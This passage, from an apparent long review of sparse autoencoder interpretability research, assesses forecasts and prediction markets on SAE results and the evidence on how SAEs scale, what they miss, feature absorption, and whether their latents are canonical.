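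The eight probabilities add up to 1.65 expected successes. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the total should be well under 1. Shah wrote that if the company's interpretability team got a good result on any one of the eight, it would probably publish that result alone rather than wait for more. The next paper might also report negative results, test a use that wasn't on the list, or study SAEs for their own sake. Shah called "next SAE paper to come out" a "really fragile resolution criterion" because it depends on what a team considers enough for a paper, and recommended asking whether each of the eight would happen by a certain date.

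Probabilities can add up to more than 1 if the outcomes can happen together. For ten fair coins, the probabilities of heads add up to 5. But if a paper achieves at most one of the eight things, the total can't exceed 1. Casper answered that 1.65 results in one paper didn't seem too crazy, but also promised not to complain much if the next paper did one thing really well. Another reader took Casper to mean the next *big* paper, which would be less likely to report a failure. This reading makes 1.65 more plausible, but it also makes the question even harder to settle because someone has to decide which papers are big.

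Casper promised to grade these predictions as before, but doesn't appear to have done so. Shah's warning proved apt, because in March 2025 Google DeepMind's team published negative results about SAEs, one of the possibilities Shah had listed. Under the announcement, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, reposted an exchange in which Neel Nanda said that several attempts at practical tasks had failed, including unlearning (making a model lose particular knowledge). All eight predictions failed if the DeepMind results count as the next paper, though the answer could in principle differ if a shorter note from one of the companies counts instead.

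A more generous test drops the "next paper" rule and accepts a result from anyone up to the end of 2026. Three papers come closest to mattering. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that simple baselines beat SAEs at steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replied that SAEs can do about as well as LoRA on such steering tests if researchers select and label the latents properly. *Sieve* (Karvonen, Pai and colleagues, 2024) used SAE latents to stop a model from writing a kind of code that a software company didn't want.

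| Prediction | Probability | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 60% | Probably missed | Google DeepMind's unlearning attempt failed; the fault in *Sieve* was a coding habit, which isn't harmful in the intended sense |
| Find new attacks that work through the model's input | 20% | Missed | No known success against standard attack methods |
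| Detect anomalies | 20% | Missed | No known success; the failed probing tests used labelled examples, which is a different task |
| Fix a harmful behaviour that was clearly not in the training data | 15% | Missed | No known success, and harder than the 60% prediction |
| Train the model further through its latents | 15% | Near miss | *Steering LLMs?* reports results close to LoRA's, but for steering with selected latents |
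| Make arbitrary edits | 15% | Probably missed | Wu and colleagues found SAEs behind simple methods; the 2026 reply depends on careful selection of latents |
| Attack or harden the model by changing its latents | 10% | Missed | No known success against similar methods that don't use SAEs |
| Make the model resist harmful behaviours that were not in the training data | 10% | Missed | No known success against compression, the baseline Casper named |

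Five of the eight predicted outcomes are judged not to have happened because no success is known, which is weaker evidence than a failed attempt. If all eight are counted as not having happened, the Brier score is 0.066, far better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for each. About two thirds of the total penalty comes from the one outcome that Casper thought more likely than not.

In May, Casper gave a 25% probability to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour, and doubted that the fix would compete with screening the training data. Five months later he gave it 60%, even though the definition now required a competitive result. Casper is a leading critic of SAE research, yet this forecast, the largest error in his numerical record, was too optimistic.

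### A market on eight out of ten

After the May list came out, somebody turned it into a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events and the price of a share serves as a probability. The question, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, had a deadline of 26 May 2025. The results had to be public and involve a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance one at most 20 points below it on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The price was 16% at one point during trading, and the question resolved NO on 2 June.

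Since three of the ten things had already happened, YES required at least five of the other seven. If those seven are independent and have the probabilities Casper gave them, the chance of five or more is about 0.06%. For that chance to be 16%, each of the seven would need a probability of about 46%.

Casper was forecasting what one company would put into one paper, while the market covered anyone's work over a year, so the gap between the two numbers doesn't by itself show that the traders were wildly overoptimistic. The seven results are also correlated. A team that could reliably repair harmful behaviour through latents could perhaps make arbitrary edits too, so a large number of successes is likelier than the calculation assumes. However, the requirement for a model near the level of Claude 3 Sonnet ruled out most academic work, which used smaller models.

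The wording may also explain some of the gap. The market's creator pasted in all ten of Casper's predictions, including the asides, and these are notes on what a report might contain. Some require an SAE to beat a baseline, while others only describe experiments, so it is unclear whether a failed attempt at arbitrary edits would count as an accomplishment. Casper wrote that such edits wouldn't work well, but in the same sentence was "confident that SAE's would be competitive" with other editing methods, presumably meaning the opposite. A trader who counted every serious attempt would have put the chance of YES much higher than one who counted only wins over baselines.

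The market was tiny. Fifteen people had traded when the price stood at 16% and eighteen by the end, with about 2,800 mana changing hands. Manifold gives new users 1,000 mana free, and the most successful trader on this question made 237. At a price of 16%, someone certain the answer was no had to tie up 84 mana to win 16, so traders had very little reason to research the question properly and correct the price. The creator resolved the market by presuming that the eight hadn't happened and giving traders a short time to object.

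A market like this can show that a few interested people thought success was possible. It can't distinguish a 1% chance from a 10% chance, and its price shouldn't stand in for expert opinion.

### When the small print decides

*Mantic Monday* (2026), a forecasting column at Astral Codex Ten, describes resolution criteria as the small print that defines what counts as the event happening. In its example, a question on whether Iran's supreme leader would be out of power would resolve as true if something "prevented" him from fulfilling his duties, which leaves unclear whether a brief interruption would count. Questions about AI research are harder to resolve because there's often no agreed event to look for. Jacob Pfau, of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, guessed that fewer than 5% of questions on the betting site Polymarket have contentious resolutions, but thought the AI questions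 on the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus were a lot worse.

The largest market with a bearing on SAEs was Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research*, which drew 163 traders and about 38,000 mana. It concerned a team that OpenAI had set up to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and it ran until the start of 2027. The creator listed several achievements that would qualify, including finding and editing the circuit that does addition in GPT-3, catching a model in deceptive alignment, and "Solve polysemanticity", the problem SAEs address. The creator also allowed for anything comparable "on an 'I know it when I see it' basis" and promised not to bet, because the decision would be subjective.

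None of this affected the resolution. Under the rules, the question would resolve NO if OpenAI dissolved the team first, and OpenAI did so on 17 May 2024, four days before the Claude 3 Sonnet paper appeared. The NO is correct, but it provides no information about polysemanticity or about whether SAEs were the way to solve it. It resulted from a reorganisation and should not be counted as a failed interpretability forecast.

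Manifold's *Is superposition true?* has a different fault. Its creator planned to settle it by a poll and listed evidence that would count for each answer. One sign for NO was that researchers had abandoned the area for different approaches. But researchers can abandon a true hypothesis because it isn't useful or because something more exciting turned up. If people gave up on SAEs for practical reasons, the question could move towards NO without any new evidence about how networks store features.

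A Manifold question by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, resolves at the end of 2026. Finding how a model places the Eiffel Tower in France isn't enough, because older kinds of AI could do things like that. Researchers have to decode something about the thinking behind newer abilities, such as talking like a person. This rules out easy successes but requires a difficult judgement about which abilities count as old. SAE researchers could produce millions of readable latents without settling the question.

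### Nanda's market on beating baselines

The best question of the period came from Nanda. Casper described it in October 2024 as a Metaculus question on whether anyone would, within the next year, successfully use SAEs or another dictionary learning technique on a downstream task and beat baselines. The question is close to the audit claim, has a deadline, and doesn't depend on who publishes what. Casper praised its rules for capturing what would be an impressive advance.

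The forecast then stood at 63%. Casper found this surprisingly low and advised people to bet on YES, partly because Nanda and collaborators at Google DeepMind and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, were evidently working on the problem. They were, but some of their results were evidence for NO.

Evidence about SAEs could change quickly. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels tested SAE-based probes during a two-week sprint in Nanda's MATS group and published an encouraging post titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" After more work, they changed the title and added a warning that their results were now "substantially more negative". Ordinary probes did just as well, even on the case studies that had excited them most. The full paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025), compared SAE-based probes with strong baselines. A forecasting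 question resolved on the basis of the first post would have recorded a success that Kantamneni and Engels later withdrew.

It is unclear how Nanda's question resolved, but someone reading it literally could have found grounds for YES well within the year. The *Sieve* study's full title includes the claim that SAEs "Beat Baselines on a Real-World Task", and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) reports that simple classifiers built on SAE latents beat models fine-tuned for the task.

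It's unclear whether these are the successes the question had in mind, because SAEs beat the baselines that the researchers tried, but nobody had shown that they beat the best available one. In *Sieve*, the unwanted code used regular expressions, a notation for describing patterns in text. A program can find these automatically, so readers suggested the simpler remedy of checking the output and generating it again if it contains one. Adam Karvonen agreed that this was a strong baseline that the team hadn't considered. Marks was impressed by the study, but put about 30% on the possibility that the team had just been unlucky with its probes, which would have won with better training data.

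By March 2025 Nanda was sceptical, writing in the exchange with Marks that the few successes on downstream tasks either "felt pretty niche and contrived" or belonged to discovery, where researchers use an SAE to come up with ideas about a model. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) argues that discovery is what SAEs are good for, and that the disappointing comparisons tested them on concepts people already knew. Someone who accepts discovery as a downstream task, and can find a fair baseline for it, might reasonably answer YES to a question where Nanda's probing results favour NO.

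## How far the method scaled, and at what cost

Companies have published training runs since 2024 that let anyone check whether SAEs scale. "Scale" can mean that training succeeds on large models, that the resulting latents stay readable, or that the dictionary preserves the model's behavior. The evidence is strong for training, mixed for readability and weakest for preservation.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

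Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose this location because they expected to find abstract concepts there, and because the residual stream is smaller than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute.

A badly chosen setting wastes a lot of money on a run of this size, so the team worked out the settings from runs that used less compute. The compute a run needs is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. For each compute budget, the team looked for the combination of latents and steps that gave the lowest loss. That loss followed a power law, so each time the budget grew by a fixed factor, the loss shrank by roughly a fixed proportion. The best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of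 steps. The team used these trends to set the length of the 34-million-latent run and to narrow the choice of learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights.

In all three dictionaries, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. But many latents were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. The dead share was about 2% in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. That leaves roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million that worked, so making the dictionary 32 times larger gave only about 11 times as many working latents.

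The latents the team chose to show were far more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fired on division by zero and other programming errors. When the researchers clamped it to three times its maximum, Claude produced a false error message for correct code. Another latent fired on functions that add numbers, including one that only calls another function to do the adding. When the researchers clamped this latent to five times its maximum, Claude gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

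### GPT-4

Two weeks later, OpenAI reported a dictionary for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). The dictionary had 16 million latents and was trained on activations from 40 billion tokens, taken from a layer five sixths of the way through the model. Its TopK design keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 in advance and avoids the shrinkage that the older L1 penalty causes.

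They also largely solved the problem of dead latents. At the start of training, they set each latent to detect the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction. They added a second loss term that trains dead latents to rebuild what the live ones miss. Only 7% of the 16 million latents ended up dead, compared with up to 90% in test runs without these measures.

Larger dictionaries still took much more compute to train. The number of tokens needed for training to converge on GPT-4 activations grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Compute per token is proportional to n, so total compute grew roughly as n^1.65, and ten times as many latents required about 45 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues expected the token trend to break down eventually, because each latent would otherwise receive almost no training signal.

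The activations of larger language models are also harder to reconstruct. With the number of active latents (k) held constant, Gao and colleagues needed more latents to reach the same error on a larger model, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) reports figures that fit this pattern. Its SAEs had about 32,000 latents, of which 32 were active, and explained 79.6% of the variance in the activations of Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters (learned weights), but only 74.3% in the 8-billion-parameter version. SAEs for larger models therefore take more computation, both because they need more latents and because each latent has to cover a longer activation.

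### Covering every layer

Anthropic and OpenAI each studied a single layer of a model that outsiders couldn't inspect, whereas Google DeepMind released dictionaries for many layers of its open Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) includes more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million latents in total. They cover every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models at three sites (attention output, MLP output and residual stream), plus three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model.

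The project used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Google DeepMind (2024) also estimated that it used about 15% of the compute for training Gemma 2 9B, not counting the compute for running the larger model that Gemma 2 9B learned from. That is well below the limit Templeton and colleagues set, which was the compute for training the model itself.

But these dictionaries were small. The widest that Google DeepMind trained at every layer of the 9-billion-parameter model had 131,072 latents, and the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had 256 times as many. If only a tenth of the 15% went on those 131,072-latent dictionaries, widening them all 256-fold with no extra training data would take nearly four times as much compute as training the model itself. With these methods, a company can therefore practically cover every layer or train very large dictionaries,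 but not both.

The method also required a lot of storage. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (a pebibyte is roughly 1.1 million gigabytes) because storing them on disk for 10 to 100 days usually cost less than a tenth as much as generating them again. Activations for 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 tebibytes.

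Koriagin and colleagues found that much of this storage is unnecessary if the aim is a low average error. They saved a smaller set of activations and replayed it many times. For a dictionary of about 16,000 latents and a training run of 1.28 billion tokens, replaying 20 million activations did nearly as well as using fresh ones throughout the run. Across their main experiments, replay cut storage by a factor of 4 to 64, and larger dictionaries needed larger sets.

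However, replay can't teach an SAE a feature that is missing from the saved set. If a feature appears independently with probability p at each token, a set of U activations misses it with probability (1 − p)^U. For a feature that appears once in 100 million tokens, a set of 40 million has about a 67% chance of missing it, while 1.28 billion fresh activations would almost certainly include it. Tokens in real text are not independent, so these numbers are only illustrative, but reusing a small set of activations could matter to an auditor looking for rare behaviour even if it hardly affects the average error.

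*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's second release, was much larger. It covered every layer of the five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. Every layer had dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, and four layers of each model also had one with a million. The release included transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate the computation of an MLP layer instead of reconstructing an activation.

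Google DeepMind's public announcement of *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as the first release, and more than 1 trillion trained parameters. The Gemma 3 models have about 88 billion parameters in total, counting base and chat versions separately, so the tools for interpreting them have more than ten times as many parameters as the models.

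McDougall and colleagues also tried to capture features that may be spread over several layers. A tool that reads and reconstructs many layers at once could do this, but its parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, as does the compute needed by simple implementations. The team reduced the growth in compute to roughly proportional to the number of layers and split the parameters across many chips. But it trained tools spanning every layer only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

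### Dictionaries for newer and larger models

Other groups have since applied the method to much larger models, mostly one layer at a time. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, announced open SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and then trained two on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) calls these the first public SAEs for a model of that scale. The download, *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, includes databases of the texts that most strongly activate each latent, because few independent researchers can run R1.

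Goodfire found that steering R1 failed from the start of its written reasoning and worked only after the model had produced its usual opening words about what the user had asked. With some latents, stronger steering first returned R1 to its normal behaviour, and still stronger steering made it incoherent. Goodfire hadn't studied either effect systematically.

The largest model with a publicly documented SAE is Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with about a trillion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer, about 33 terabytes after compression. Goodfire's software processed 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight graphics processors, so ten such machines needed about six hours, or 480 processor-hours. That is a modest expense for a company, but it doesn't include training the SAE. Goodfire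 showed some latents and used them to steer the model, but gave no figures in that account for reconstruction error or lost performance.

Alibaba's Qwen team released the broadest set of sparse autoencoders outside Google. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with up to 35 billion parameters, and almost all its autoencoders have a negligible number of dead latents.

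| Model | Parameters | Layers with a dictionary | Latents in the largest dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Undisclosed | One | 34 million |
| GPT-4 | Undisclosed | One | 16 million |
| Gemma 2 | 2 and 9 billion | All | 1 million |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | Three | 131,072 |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | All | 1 million |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 1.7 to 35 billion | All | About 128,000 |
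| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | One | Not in the announcement |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | About 1 trillion | One | Not in the announcement |

Smaller efforts have multiplied too. By October 2026 Neuronpedia, a website for browsing and testing latents, listed SAEs for Google's Gemma 4, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B, several of them credited to individual researchers. Training an SAE on a mid-sized model no longer requires a large laboratory, but a full set is still expensive. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the cost of training and the limited choice of open SAEs as their reasons for releasing another set for Qwen3.

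Much less is public about dictionaries for closed models. Anthropic has used SAE latents to audit newer Claude models before release, but there seems to be no public account of those dictionaries' size, coverage and cost as detailed as the 2024 papers. Neuronpedia lists open models, so a closed model's absence from it isn't evidence that the developer has no dictionary for that model. Even for Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic withheld the model's size and left the units off some plots, so outsiders can't work out what share of the model's training compute the dictionaries used.

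On training alone, Anthropic's 2023 judgement has held up well. In about two years, engineers scaled the method from a model with 512 neurons to one with a trillion parameters, and they fixed the problem of dead latents, which had made up most of the largest Claude dictionary. Neither advance required a new theory of how models represent concepts.

### Whether the latents stay readable

The best evidence that latents stay readable in a large model comes from random samples. Templeton and colleagues repeated Anthropic's 2023 activity-prediction test on 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, using Claude 3 Opus, a stronger model than Sonnet, as the rater. The latents scored significantly better than the neurons on average. Most latents also weren't copies of individual neurons. In a sample from the 1-million-latent dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier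 layer.

Neurons are an easy baseline to beat, though. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that a large fraction of the random activations they looked at, "especially in GPT-4", were "not yet adequately monosemantic", meaning that the latent didn't consistently represent one recognisable thing. They thought better techniques and larger dictionaries might fix this.

McDougall and colleagues found that wider dictionaries for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model reconstructed activations better without becoming noticeably harder to interpret. A language model gave the latents similar interpretability scores across dictionary widths, and rarer latents scored slightly higher. The result is encouraging, but the model is small, and Anthropic's 2023 control experiment had already shown that a network with shuffled weights can score well on automated interpretability.

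Such scores may also become less trustworthy as dictionaries grow. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that predicts firing on every "stop" can still score highly if the measure mainly rewards identifying the cases where the latent does fire. Larger dictionaries contain more latents this specific, so the measure would miss more explanations that are too broad.

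Monitoring for a concept requires a latent that fires whenever the concept is present, as well as a good description of the texts that make it fire. Templeton and colleagues found the first requirement harder to measure. As a basic check, they confirmed that the Golden Gate Bridge latent responded strongly to the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, but they noted that measurement gets harder as concepts become more abstract.

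### Whether the dictionary preserves what the model does

In the most informative test of how much the dictionary preserved, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the 16-million-latent dictionary's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. The loss rose to the level they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The same dictionary gets 98.2% on the usual loss-recovered score. This is compatible with the compute figure because the score overstates how well SAEs perform. It compares them with setting the activation to zero, which damages the model so badly, especially in the residual stream, that even a poor reconstruction can score well. The compute figure is harsher because prediction loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a small increase in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute. The compute figure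 doesn't show which abilities suffered, which matters a great deal for an audit because an SAE might preserve ordinary grammar while losing what the model uses for difficult reasoning.

Larger dictionaries reduce the damage, but perhaps only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to their GPT-4 SAEs, where n is the number of latents, k the number active at once, and L the share of the variance that the SAE fails to explain:

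L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With 128 active latents, the formula gives an unexplained share of about 28% for a million latents and 23% for 16 million. Its second term doesn't depend on n, the dictionary size, so the predicted error stays above about 18% however many latents are added.

Koriagin and colleagues found a similar limit in Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 active latents. Doubling the dictionary from about 16,000 to 32,000 latents raised explained variance by 2.8 percentage points, but doubling it from 64,000 to 128,000 added only 1.7, bringing it to 72%. Their fitted curve levels off at 76%. An SAE of a different design with about 100 active latents reached 76% with a dictionary of only 32,000, so the ceiling depends on how many latents may be active. Allowing more active latents improves the reconstruction but gives a person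 more latents to read for each token.

It is still unclear what the floor consists of, and the scaling claim partly depends on the answer. Gao and colleagues weren't sure at first that there should be a floor. They suggested that activations may contain unstructured noise, or other kinds of structure that an SAE can't represent. Losing noise that the model ignores would do no harm. But if the remainder is structure that the model uses, the obstacle is scientific after all, because no amount of compute will recover that structure with the same kind of SAE.

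It also matters where researchers insert the SAE. In both Gemma releases, reconstructing the residual stream damaged the model's predictions more than reconstructing attention or MLP outputs. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because later layers receive everything from earlier ones through the residual stream, while any one layer's output adds only a little to it. The Claude and GPT-4 dictionaries were trained on the residual stream.

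*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates upper bounds on the gap between a network's original behavior and its behavior when an SAE replaces part of it. For Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, this certified gap widens in deeper layers. The bounds are loose for these SAEs because each latent jumps from zero once it passes a threshold, so some of the gap may come from the method of calculation.

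Anthropic gave these doubts more prominence when it posted the Claude 3 Sonnet paper to arXiv, the public research archive, in May 2026. The 2024 web version had no abstract. It opened by reporting that the team had extracted "high-quality features" from Claude, and the warnings in its introduction were about reading too much into the safety-related ones. The 2026 abstract still presents the work as answering whether the method scales beyond small models, but it ends by saying that the set of features is incomplete and that the team lacks rigorous ways to tell whether the features "faithfully capture model computations". The 2024 version acknowledged both problems, but much further down. The headline result that Casper thought easy to misuse is unchanged.

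## Whether the dictionaries list a model's features

A dictionary could keep 95% of the variance and still miss a concept an auditor cares about, even if another that keeps only 75% contains them all. Judging whether a dictionary lists a model's features therefore requires knowing which concepts are missing. Templeton and colleagues looked for missing concepts directly, using things that Claude 3 Sonnet could clearly give information about.

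### Concepts without a latent

For each concept, the team gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description picked out the concept specifically. A description that covered physicists of Feynman's era didn't count, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" just barely did.

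Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. But in the largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents, the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

The team then checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often its name appeared in the text. Among elements, this ranged from almost never for obscure ones to almost always for those people often write about. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. For the largest dictionary, which had about 12 million working latents, that is slightly less than once in 12 million tokens.

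By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary of about a billion working latents, some 80 times as many. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a feature to learn it, as the team suggested, the training text must also grow 80-fold. Compute rises with both dictionary size and training text, so it would grow about 7,000-fold. Under the milder trend that Gao and colleagues measured on GPT-4, it would grow about 1,500-fold. Both figures are rough extrapolations for a single layer.

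A reconstruction can preserve a concept that has no latent of its own, because other latents can represent it in combination. Templeton and colleagues pointed out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Such combinations are more useful to the model than to an auditor, who would have to notice that several latents that seem harmless individually represent something dangerous together.

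### What the dictionaries leave out

Two months after the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, Olah discussed the concepts missing from its dictionary in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection that Anthropic asked readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. The dictionary had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections, and there must be at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood. Olah took this to suggest at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. There might also be features that each serve to recall one memorised passage.

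Olah called the rare features that SAEs miss the possible "dark matter" of neural networks. An SAE finds the most common features first, and better SAEs find rarer ones. Most features might still be too rare for any practical SAE to find without a method that is orders of magnitude more efficient. Olah added that rare features matter less because they seldom come up, but this doesn't help an auditor much, since the behaviour an auditor fears may be rare too.

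Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that features an SAE hasn't learned yet make up only part of its error. They took public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B and tried to predict each reconstruction error from a weighted sum of the original activation's numbers. The weighted sum captured about half of the error on average, ranging from 15% to 72% between dictionaries. The size of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variation explained.

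As dictionaries grew with the number of active latents held fixed, the predictable part of the error shrank in the middle layers, as one would expect if it contained features that larger dictionaries learn. The unpredictable part stayed roughly the same size across dictionaries whose widths differed by orders of magnitude. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the unpredictable part alone, the SAEs reconstructed it poorly and produced latents that were harder to interpret.

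In the experiments on Gemma and Llama, the unpredictable part of the error harmed the models' predictions about as much as its size would suggest. The models therefore seem to use the information in it, and the floor that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-4 may not be harmless noise. Larger dictionaries of the same kind don't seem to capture this information. A slower, more careful way of choosing the active latents reduced the unpredictable part very slightly. Adding information from the SAEs of earlier layers reduced it more, which fits the suspicion that some features are spread over several layers.

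### Latents that stay silent

A list is also of limited use if an entry doesn't fire when its concept is present. Anthropic tried to measure this by having Claude rate how relevant 160,000 short passages were to each of four concepts. One concept, the Golden Gate Bridge, appeared in too few passages for the test. For the other three, the researchers' names for the latents described them imperfectly, and there was some evidence that each broad topic was split among several latents.

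Some of this sharing is harmless. As a dictionary grows, a broad latent often splits into narrower ones. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest Claude dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) reported in *A is for Absorption* that one Gemma dictionary had a latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase one, so no information is lost if both are found.

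Absorption is a worse form of splitting. A general latent stops firing on certain cases because a more specific latent represents the general feature in those cases, and the general latent's description doesn't indicate these exceptions. The training loss described in the first section is enough to cause absorption.

Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The word "sun" gives the activation s, and "short" gives s + t, because "short" also starts with S. Here are two dictionaries that both reconstruct the two words perfectly:

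| Dictionary | Active on "sun" | Active on "short" | Loss on "short" (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable: d₁ = s, d₂ = t | f₁ = 1 | f₁ = 1, f₂ = 1 | 0.200 |
| Absorbing: d₁ = s, d₂ = (s + t)/√2 | f₁ = 1 | f₂ = 1.41 | 0.141 |

The absorbing dictionary has the lower loss because it describes "short" with one latent instead of two. An encoder can easily produce this pattern by computing f₁ as the amount of s in the activation minus the amount of t, which gives 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". Training therefore favours a "starts with S" latent that does not activate on "short". This does not raise the loss on other words, since "short" always starts with S.

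Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy setting with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. But when one feature could occur only alongside a second, more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

They found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B. In a third-layer dictionary of about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that were correct with the share of S-words it caught, was 0.81 out of 1. It didn't fire on "short", but latent 1085, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", did. Latent 1085's direction pointed only slightly towards "starts with S", but the latent fired about five times as strongly as 6510 normally does, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

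To check that the model relied on it, the team asked Gemma for the first letter of "short" and switched latents off one at a time. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. After the team removed the part of its direction that pointed towards "starts with S", switching the latent off had almost no effect. The information about the first letter was in a latent that any reader would have labelled "short".

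The team found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds from Google DeepMind, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. This is a problem for the enumeration plan, because the obvious way to find missing concepts is to train a wider dictionary, which makes the general latents less reliable. The team thought its measure probably understated the problem, since it counted only cases in which the main latents did not activate at all and one other latent clearly took over. Gaps in a "deception" latent would also be much harder to notice, because researchers can check a word's first letter but have no comparable set of correct answers for deception.

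### Whether latents are basic units

Some researchers hoped SAEs would find a set of units that was not only complete but also unique and made of parts that don't divide further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set "canonical" and tests whether larger dictionaries come closer to it.

Their first method, stitching, adds latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If a latent improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, which is now included twice. The team applied this method to eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and to two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

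Larger dictionaries did contain information that smaller ones lacked. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in a smaller dictionary of 768 latents. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary's squared error was 0.59 higher on text where this latent was active than on other text, while the larger dictionary's was only 0.29 higher.

Other latents in the larger dictionaries seemed to be combinations of several latents from the smaller ones. The sparsity penalty can cause this. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents to describe a blue square. With nine latents, one for each combination, it needs only one, so the sparsity penalty is lower. The "blue square" latent is readable but adds no information beyond the separate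 colour and shape latents. Unlike absorption, this happens even when the two features are unrelated.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary. The second SAE described 49,152 latents using 2,304 "meta-latents", with about four active for each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents that included scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

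These decompositions are suggestive but incomplete, since the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the original latents' directions. A model could also have a genuine Einstein feature whose direction lies near those for scientists and Germany because the concepts are related. The experiments covered only two small models, and no dictionary was close in size to Claude's. Still, the results make it hard to argue that a larger dictionary lists a model's features more accurately, and Leask and colleagues advise choosing the size to suit the task.

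### Different seeds, different lists

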